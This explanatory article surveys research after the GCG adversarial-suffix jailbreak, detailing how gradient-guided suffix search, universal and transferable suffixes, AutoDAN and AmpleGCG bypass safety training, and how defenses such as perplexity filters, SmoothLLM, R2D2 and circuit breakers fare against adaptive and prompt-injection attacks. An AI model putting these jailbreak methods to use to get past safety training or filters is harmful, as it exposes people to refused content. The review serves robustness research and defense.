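# Research that followed the GCG attack: defenses, faster variants and robustness benchmarks

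## What was the 2023 GCG attack, and what did it show?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that searches for a short string of text to add to the end of a request that a safety-trained language model would normally refuse, so that the model answers it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published it in July 2023. Much of the later work on language model robustness involves defending against GCG, making it faster or using it as a standard test.

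Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model on a large body of text and then train it further to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce content it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, for instance by telling ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should never say. GCG instead uses an algorithm to search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen to cause a jailbreak. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) Most suffixes look like gibberish, so they have high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity filters were therefore an early defense.

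The search is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs the model's weights and its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone can obtain these for a model with downloadable weights, but outsiders can attack a commercial chatbot only as a black box, by sending text and reading the reply. A suffix found on an open model sometimes also works on a closed one, which is called transfer. A universal suffix works on many different requests. Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can be very different for the same attack. A judge, which may be a simple rule, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded.

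Automatic searches for adversarial text had a poor record before GCG. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, could make a model emit a toxic phrase of just one to three tokens. With the adversarial tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. GBDA succeeded 16% and 1% of the time. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks were weak, because brute force found successful inputs in cases where the existing methods had found none. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and about a month later GCG did. Its six authors include Carlini and Nasr.

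### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built GCG from parts that had appeared before in similar forms. The choice of target matters as much as the search method. GCG targets only the opening of the reply, an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun this way tends to go on to answer the request. GCG doesn't target one particular harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and each answer fits only one request. The target includes the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also raise the probability of "Sure".

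The loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, is the negative log probability of that opening. For an input x (the request plus the suffix) and a target opening made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, it is

L(x) = −log p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives the whole opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7.

Tokens are discrete, so the usual method of adjusting an input by small amounts does not apply. One alternative is to try every possible change of a single token, but with a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 32,000, that means running the model on 640,000 candidates at every step.

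GCG reduces this number in two stages. It first computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix, treating the choice of token as continuous. The gradient gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token were placed there. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, which leaves 5,120 candidates. The estimates are unreliable because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. So GCG draws 512 of the candidates at random, runs the model on each and calculates the loss exactly. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. In the published pseudocode, it replaces the old suffix even when its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

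Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 exact tests. Trying every single-token change at each step would have taken 320 million. The attack is still slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, puts the time for one test case at about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, running on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

GCG's closest predecessor is *AutoPrompt* (2020), a method for extracting knowledge from language models rather than jailbreaking them. It already used gradients to shortlist replacements, then tested them exactly. AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this seemingly minor change mattered. It probably helps because many positions have no useful replacement at a given step, so testing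 only one of them wastes the step.

The algorithm makes a suffix universal by adding up the losses and gradients for several requests and looking for the change that lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. The algorithm can also add up losses and gradients across models that share a vocabulary, and Zou and colleagues used this to look for suffixes that would transfer to other models.

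### Results on the models under attack

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviors, to test their attack. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. The behaviors are instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The set is less varied than its size suggests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) counted 25 instructions containing the word "bomb".

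Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 exact strings they wanted the model to output. GCG succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for its predecessor, AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with more thorough safety training, the figures were 57% and 3%. The gap was smaller for individual behaviors, at 99% to 95% on Vicuna and 56% to 45% on Llama-2. The researchers then used each method to optimize a single suffix on 25 behaviors and tested it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna, both methods reached 98%. On Llama-2, GCG's suffix worked on 84% of the new behaviors and AutoPrompt's on 35%. GCG therefore improved on AutoPrompt mostly when the model had more safety training or the target was an exact string.

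The Llama-2 figures have proved hard to repeat. Meade and colleagues optimized three universal suffixes with the original settings and the original judge, a list of refusal phrases. Their best suffix worked on 59.7% of new behaviors, and the average was 38%. They attributed the difference to the random choice of the 25 training behaviors. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates on Llama-2-7B, which range from 23.7% to 88%. Part of that spread comes from differences in what was tested. In the original paper, a universal suffix reached 88% on the behaviors it was optimized for, while suffixes tailored to single behaviors reached only 56%. The search is also random, so results can vary widely between runs.

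### Transfer to commercial chatbots

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had broken Meta's open chatbot when co-author Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, a closed model, and it worked. For the full experiment, Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another family of open chatbots. They then added the suffixes to requests for 388 harmful behaviors and sent the resulting prompts to commercial systems.

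| Share of 388 behaviors elicited (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row is the one that people usually quote, and it needs care. It counts a behavior as elicited if any of four suffixes worked: the three short ones or all three strung together. For PaLM-2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues also looked at eight replies each time and counted a success if any one of them complied. An attacker who can try repeatedly would indeed do this, but the rate for a single suffix is much lower. (The paper's running text has slightly different figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

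The attack succeeded much more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected this was because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had long found that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. Claude 2's low figure might therefore reflect the lack of a similar copy to develop attacks on, rather than real robustness. The researchers proposed building such copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose. They also told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publication and expected the particular strings to stop working.

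### Later tests of transfer

Meade and colleagues then tested transfer on 13 open models, using the same combinations of source models and three suffixes for each. They measured how far a suffix raised the ASR above that of the plain request, using a classifier called Llama Guard to judge the replies. The results differed by type of safety training. Some models had been trained with preference optimization, which uses judgments of which replies are better. For three of these, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero. Suffixes did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Models trained only to imitate example answers were far easier to break, though they refused plain harmful requests about as often. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

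Some of this is a failure of the search rather than of transfer. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of three suffixes optimized directly on the model elicited nothing after 24 hours, and a suffix that fails on the model it was optimized for is unlikely to work on others.

A NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that suffixes optimized on only one model and one request can still be universal and transferable. The best of 50 suffixes made on Llama-2 jailbroke that model on 92% of requests. The same 50 included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5.

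These results depend heavily on selecting the best suffix. The full version of *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of such strong suffixes below 10%. Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix separately for each target model, using its score on the same 50 requests they then reported. Their results are compatible with those of Meade and colleagues, who published an average over three suffixes. Such an average will usually miss a rare strong suffix, while a maximum over 50 will find it. Huang and colleagues also found that transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 stayed fairly low even for the best suffixes, and that plain GCG suffixes made on Llama-3 reached 20% on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4.

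More surprisingly, Huang and colleagues found that suffixes for Llama-2 worked 34% of the time on the request they were made for, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of requests. The original Llama-2 results had the same pattern. This could not happen if GCG found the best possible suffix for each request, so the search must stop well short of the optimum. They point to luck in individual runs, the choice of request, and a loss that may be a poor guide to what produces a jailbreak.

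Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the cause of transfer. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. They then measured each suffix against the model's refusal direction, which is the average internal activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed activations strongly against the refusal direction. Requests that activated this direction only weakly before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether a suffix for one would work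 on the other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. These findings are correlations in models of at most 13 billion parameters, although Ball and colleagues used them to make stronger suffixes.

A suffix that fails on a new model can still shorten the search for one that works. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, observed that the first token of the target opening is the hardest to obtain. They searched for a suffix that produced this token on Mistral, then continued the search on Llama-2. With 500 steps in total, the success rate on test behaviors rose from 19.5% to 28.9%.

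Newer models resist both the direct attack and the transferred one. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that white-box GCG succeeded on 5% of AdvBench requests with Llama-3-8B and 77% with Mistral. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers a different use, hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes from the small open model Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

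*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) allowed 15 queries for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as jailbroken if any query succeeded. Transferred GCG suffixes jailbroke 99% of requests on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. Sending each plain request 15 times with no attack succeeded for 56%, 7% and 5%. Repeating the plain request therefore achieved more than half the suffixes' success rate on GPT-3.5 and did slightly better than the suffixes on Claude Sonnet 4.

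## Which defenses stop GCG, and do they survive an attacker who adapts?

Several defenses stop ordinary GCG suffixes almost completely. Fewer withstand an adaptive attack, which the attacker has redesigned with knowledge of the defense. In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers regularly reported high robustness for new defenses that variants of simple, known attacks later broke. Against GCG, researchers have tried filtering or rewriting the prompt, combining the model's responses to several altered copies of the prompt, and retraining the model.

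### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

The simplest defense exploits the high perplexity of most GCG suffixes. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter in September 2023. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes the average negative log probability per token,

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

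and rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value for any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter lets harmful requests through and reacts only to strange text. A long, fluent request can hide a short burst of gibberish in the average. The windowed version of the filter therefore splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk scores too high.

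On five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the plain filter missed 1% of GCG attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four, and the windowed filter missed none. But on average, the plain filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% when ChatGLM computed the perplexity to 16% when Guanaco did. Jain and colleagues thought that no service could refuse so many ordinary requests, and suggested passing flagged prompts on to a second defense instead.

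An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss that GCG tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity

A larger α puts more weight on fluent text. At α = 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix. GCG has little room to make a suffix both effective and fluent, because it changes one token at a time out of about 20, and a token that makes the model more likely to comply will rarely also fit the text around it. Attacks on images can meet two goals more easily because they can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts.

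Shortening the suffix helped the attacker more. With α at 0.1, cutting it from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average attack success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed a filter with a ten-token window from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up because text optimizers were weak, and warned that this could change quickly.

They also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The paraphrase usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. On Vicuna, the ASR fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing can only remove the suffix, so the model still has to refuse the request itself. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered scores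 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, by roughly 10% to 15%.

Paraphrasing has a clearer weakness than the filter, because an attacker can look for an input that makes the paraphraser write out the adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues showed this by running GCG on a Llama-2-7B-Chat paraphraser until it reproduced a ten-token adversarial string exactly. GCG needs the paraphraser's weights, and the researchers expected the attack to be much harder without them.

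Retokenization, a milder defense, randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". At the best setting, the ASR fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no suffix (11%, up from 6%), perhaps because its safety training had covered only normally tokenized text. Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack by using suffixes made of single characters, which leave little to split. These did no better than ordinary suffixes on Vicuna or Guanaco, so the defense's main problem was that it stopped too few ordinary attacks.

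### SmoothLLM and its guarantee

Changing a few characters of a GCG suffix often stops it from working. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, October 2023) describes a defense that relies on this. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q percent of the characters in each, by replacing scattered characters, inserting extra ones, or overwriting one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each reply as jailbroken or safe. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote, with ties counting as safe, and returns one of the replies that agree with the result.

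Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that the defense succeeds is then

P = Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If a is 0.8, five copies succeed 94% of the time and eleven about 99%. Voting only amplifies whatever tendency a single copy has, however. If a is 0.4, five copies succeed 32% of the time and eleven only 25%.

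To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Swapping 5% of the prompt changes eight characters, and four or five of these typically land in the suffix. By their formula, a is about 99% if breaking the suffix takes two changes, but about 50% if it takes five, in which case extra copies hardly help.

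The guarantee therefore depends on a number that the defender cannot know in advance. It covers only suffixes that stop working when a few characters change, and an attacker can search for ones that keep working. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks in plain language, which can still work with a few typing errors, and it doesn't account for mistakes by the judge. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question made no sense. Their judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained none of the refusal phrases it checked for.

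In the paper's experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to undefended Vicuna and about 51% of those to undefended Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. The paper is inconsistent about how well altering a single copy works. In the text, insertions and patches cut the attack success rate below 1% when 10% of the characters change, but in the caption of the cited figure, swaps do. Neither claim fits the paper's results for two copies, where attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 14% of the time with swaps, 19% with insertions and 40% with patches. These attacks succeed only if both copies are jailbroken, so a single copy must be jailbroken at least as often. According to an appendix, the figure comes from runs with 2 to 10 copies, which would explain the low numbers.

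SmoothLLM needs N replies for every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues found that this took about four seconds per prompt, while making one attack suffix took 90 minutes or more. The loss of quality matters more than the added time. With 5% of characters swapped in 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. With patches, it fell only to 70.3%. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, swaps lowered the score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give.

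Robey and colleagues also propose a variant that keeps the original response quality by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is safe. As they describe it, the variant would also answer an unaltered attack prompt if even one copy drew a safe reply, which is hard to reconcile with the low attack success rates they report for it.

Against GCG alone, the simpler perplexity filter works as well as SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues compared the two on four models, and GCG succeeded on an average of 0.5% of requests with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM does better against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in plain language until another complies. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests with no defense, 43% with the filter and 25% with SmoothLLM. On Vicuna the figures were 82%, 81% and 47%.

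Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which can't be computed through SmoothLLM's random changes and voting, so they ran GCG on a substitute that alters tokens rather than characters, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from the defense's own developers and covers only a version of GCG. Blocking gradients doesn't help against attacks such as PAIR, which don't use them.

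A later variant replaces the random typing errors with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports a better balance between robustness and quality than competing defenses, in tests with three models and three attacks.

### Running GCG during training

Filters and votes leave the model itself as vulnerable as before, whereas adversarial training teaches it to resist attacks by training it on examples of them. GCG is awkward to use for this because each suffix is slow to generate, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. GCG still succeeded on 95% of requests, compared with 96% before the training.

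In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues put GCG inside the training loop. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts so that it doesn't have to optimize new ones from scratch for each update. At every training step it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model. One part of the training loss lowers the probability of the affirmative opening that GCG optimizes for, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and a third trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, the method replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

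GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks less similar to GCG, including PAIR and the related TAP, which explores many rewrites in parallel. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while Mistral 7B Instruct, built on the same base model, scored 6.5.

### Circuit breakers

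Four months later, an overlapping team argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) that adversarial training protects only against the attacks used in training. Any successful attack must make the model produce harmful text, so they instead tried to disrupt the internal activity that accompanies that text, whatever the prompt.

Their method trains a modified copy of the model while keeping the original for reference. Both read a set of harmful texts, and the training pushes the copy's internal activations away from the original's until the two are at right angles. If h is the original's activation and h′ the copy's, the loss is

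max(0, cos(h, h′))

which reaches zero once they no longer point in a similar direction. On a second set, of harmless conversations and suitable refusals, the training penalizes any difference between h and h′. The finished model behaves normally until it starts to produce something harmful, at which point its output tends to break down.

Zou and colleagues compared this model with R2D2 on HarmBench requests:

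| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral 7B Instruct with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP prompts made for another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |

R2D2 resists GCG slightly better than circuit breakers do, and also a multilingual attack (4.7% against 7.3%), but it does far worse in every other row of the table. It complied with plain requests more often than with GCG prompts, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognize the suffixes rather than the harmful requests. Its loss of chat quality also looks larger in this comparison. R2D2 again scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, while Mistral 7B Instruct scored 7.6 and the circuit-breaker model 7.5.

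The embedding attack in the last row of the table was meant to represent a worst-case attacker. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An embedding attack changes those numbers directly, so it can use ordinary gradient methods and inputs that match no real text. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) questioned the low figures in that row, because unconstrained attacks of this kind normally succeed every time.

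Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and began the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. The attack success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on the Mistral version and from 9.6% to 51.7% on a Llama 3 version. They then sampled 20 replies during each attack and counted a request as jailbroken if any of them complied, which raised the rate to 100% on both models. Part of the increase to 100% comes from this more generous count, though a real attacker could also keep the best of 20 replies. They did no further tuning.

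The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, so it doesn't reveal a flaw specific to circuit breakers. It requires the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistic for closed models. Jain and colleagues had already pointed out that anyone with the weights could simply train the refusals away. The attack did refute the claim that circuit breakers withstand a worst-case attacker, but it left open whether ordinary text could also defeat them.

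### Testing with adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had jailbroken the circuit-breaker model on 100% of HarmBench requests using only text. Their attack used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack prompts, updating its weights based on how well each prompt worked.

The study tested 12 defenses, including circuit breakers. Most of them target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching help a model keep track of the user's real instructions. The attack success rate against them rose from as low as 1% with a fixed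 set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%.

PIGuard and MELON were exceptions. The attack's success rate was 71% against PIGuard, a classifier that screens for injected instructions. It was 76% against MELON, which runs an AI agent a second time with a dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions, but rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. The study did not include SmoothLLM, perplexity filtering or R2D2.

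Nasr and colleagues object to testing a defense by replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks, because developers often build their defenses around such lists and real attackers will try something else. They also object to running GCG or a similar attack unchanged and with little compute. GCG is slow and fails for many reasons, so a low success rate may reflect a poor search rather than a strong defense. They think gradient attacks on text are still too unreliable to recommend, and prefer methods that write and revise whole prompts. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

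In their view, a test can never prove that a defense is robust, so a failed attack means little unless the testers tried hard to break the defense. They advise developers to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard than Jain and colleagues did in 2023. Jain and colleagues limited the attacker to the computation used by the original GCG attack, about 513,000 model evaluations, and argued that a defense is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing power, and give little credit to a defense that a cluster of processors can overcome in a day. Which standard is appropriate depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. Increasing the computation required may be enough to deter casual misuse of a chatbot, but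 not someone determined to get one dangerous answer.

The argument about compute has also weakened since 2023, because it relied on GCG-style search being the best attack available. The successful prompts that Nasr and colleagues print are mostly fluent English, such as invented company policies and fictional scenarios. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag such text, as its poor results against PAIR had already suggested.

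Nasr and colleagues are less negative about adversarial training that optimizes attacks inside the training loop, as R2D2 does. They say only this kind of adversarial training has given meaningful robustness in earlier research, and only against the types of attack used in training. R2D2's strong results against GCG and weak ones against PAIR are consistent with this.

Nasr and colleagues also see some value in detectors, the separate models that screen prompts or replies, and recommend them as a limited part of a larger defense. Detectors are easy to add to an existing system and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But combining several detectors did not stop the team's own attacks, and stricter settings would block more harmless requests.

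## How did later attacks become more readable, reusable and efficient?

Perplexity filters stop GCG's gibberish suffixes, but by the end of 2023 two teams had published automatic attacks whose prompts read like ordinary English. Other researchers tried to make GCG more efficient, because it runs a long search for each suffix, discards nearly everything it tries, and starts again for the next request.

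### Readable prompts: the two AutoDANs

Both readable attacks are called AutoDAN, after DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of hand-written prompts in which users ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The two methods are otherwise unrelated.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hand-written DAN prompt and improves it with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and makes random changes. A language model first creates the population by rewriting the prompt in many ways. Each version's fitness score is the negative of GCG's loss, so a prompt scores well if it makes the affirmative opening likely.

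The search works at two levels. Within sentences, it gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then substitutes high-scoring words for their near-synonyms in other prompts. Across whole prompts, it keeps the best few unchanged, favors high-scoring prompts as parents, swaps sentences between them, and has the language model reword some of the results. The score needs no term for readability because every change leaves fairly ordinary text. The method uses no gradients, but it needs the target model's probabilities to calculate the loss.

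The hand-written prompt alone jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 2% of requests. A simple genetic algorithm with a plainer starting prompt reached 27%, and starting from DAN instead raised this to 42%. Having a language model reword the prompts raised it to 56%, and the two-level search raised it to 61%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, use no hand-written jailbreak. Their method builds a suffix from left to right, one token at a time, much as a language model writes. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a rough score, which adds the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help the attack to the log probability of the token after the preceding text. It keeps the 512 best and scores them exactly:

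score(x) = w · log p(target | text so far, x) + log p(x | text so far)

The weight w, set to 100, balances the attack against fluency. The method samples a token, favoring high scores, and repeats the process until the best candidate stops changing. Then it fixes that token and moves to the next position.

Zhu and colleagues' design suggests two reasons why adding a fluency term to GCG had worked poorly. First, the version of GCG they tested still shortlisted tokens only by their value to the attack. It considered fluency only when it tested the shortlisted tokens exactly, and by then few readable ones were left. Second, GCG edits a suffix of fixed length, so changing an early token can disrupt all the text after it. A left-to-right search avoids this problem because it chooses each token before any later text exists.

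The attack term in the new score also has more influence when many continuations are readable. Many words can follow "by", so their log probabilities are similar and the attack term determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", almost the only readable continuation is "ing", and its log probability is too far above the others for the attack term to change the choice. The method therefore favors the attack mostly where this does little harm to fluency.

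Each team compared its method with GCG, with and without a perplexity filter. Liu and colleagues made a separate prompt for each of 520 AdvBench requests. Zhu and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests, tested it on 25 others and averaged the results of five runs. The attack success rate (ASR) in this table is the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Test | Attack | ASR (%) | ASR with filter (%) | Perplexity |
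|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 97.1 | 39.2 | 1,532 |
| | AutoDAN | 97.7 | 97.7 | 46 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 45.4 | 0.0 | 1,028 |
| | AutoDAN | 60.8 | 60.8 | 54 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 96.4 | 0.0 | 287,884 |
| | GCG with fluency term | 86.9 | 21.1 | 1,143 |
| | AutoDAN | 88.0 | 88.0 | 12 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Guanaco-7B | GCG | 96.0 | 0.0 | 615,979 |
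| | GCG with fluency term | 87.2 | 69.6 | 287 |
| | AutoDAN | 89.3 | 89.3 | 42 |

The perplexities can be compared only within each paper, because Liu and colleagues calculated them with GPT-2, while Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B and measured only the suffix. Vicuna-13B is closely related to Vicuna-7B, which probably helps explain the very low perplexity of 12, but the suffixes made on Guanaco also passed the filter.

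A stricter filter would not have helped much. Zhu and colleagues set their filter to flag 10% of ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring their attack's success rate below 60%.

Readable prompts also transferred better to the closed models of 2023. Suffixes that Zhu and colleagues made on Vicuna-7B alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66% of requests and GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG. Liu and colleagues measured a 66% success rate on GPT-3.5 for prompts made on Llama-2, compared with 17% for GCG. They suspect that following gradients fits a prompt too closely to one model. Some of Zhu and colleagues' suffixes set the request in a fictional world or demanded an elaborate output format, as human jailbreaks do, although the search had no examples to copy.

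### Reusing the results of a search

At the end of a run, GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that this suffix often fails while many others with higher losses work. The loss covers the whole target opening and scores each token as if the model had already written the ones before it. A suffix can therefore have a low total loss while the first token, "Sure", remains unlikely. When the model generates its own response, it then begins with a word such as "Sorry" and refuses.

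Liao and Sun kept every candidate suffix that GCG tested and tried each one as an attack. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of requests with at least one working suffix from 20% to 77%. They found about 12,000 working suffixes per jailbroken request on that model and about 46,000 on Vicuna.

Liao and Sun used these discarded suffixes as training data. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 for which they had suffixes that worked on both Llama-2 and Vicuna. They then trained a Llama-2 model, AmpleGCG, to write suffixes for a given request. It produces 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. For 99 of 100 test requests, at least one of the 200 jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat.

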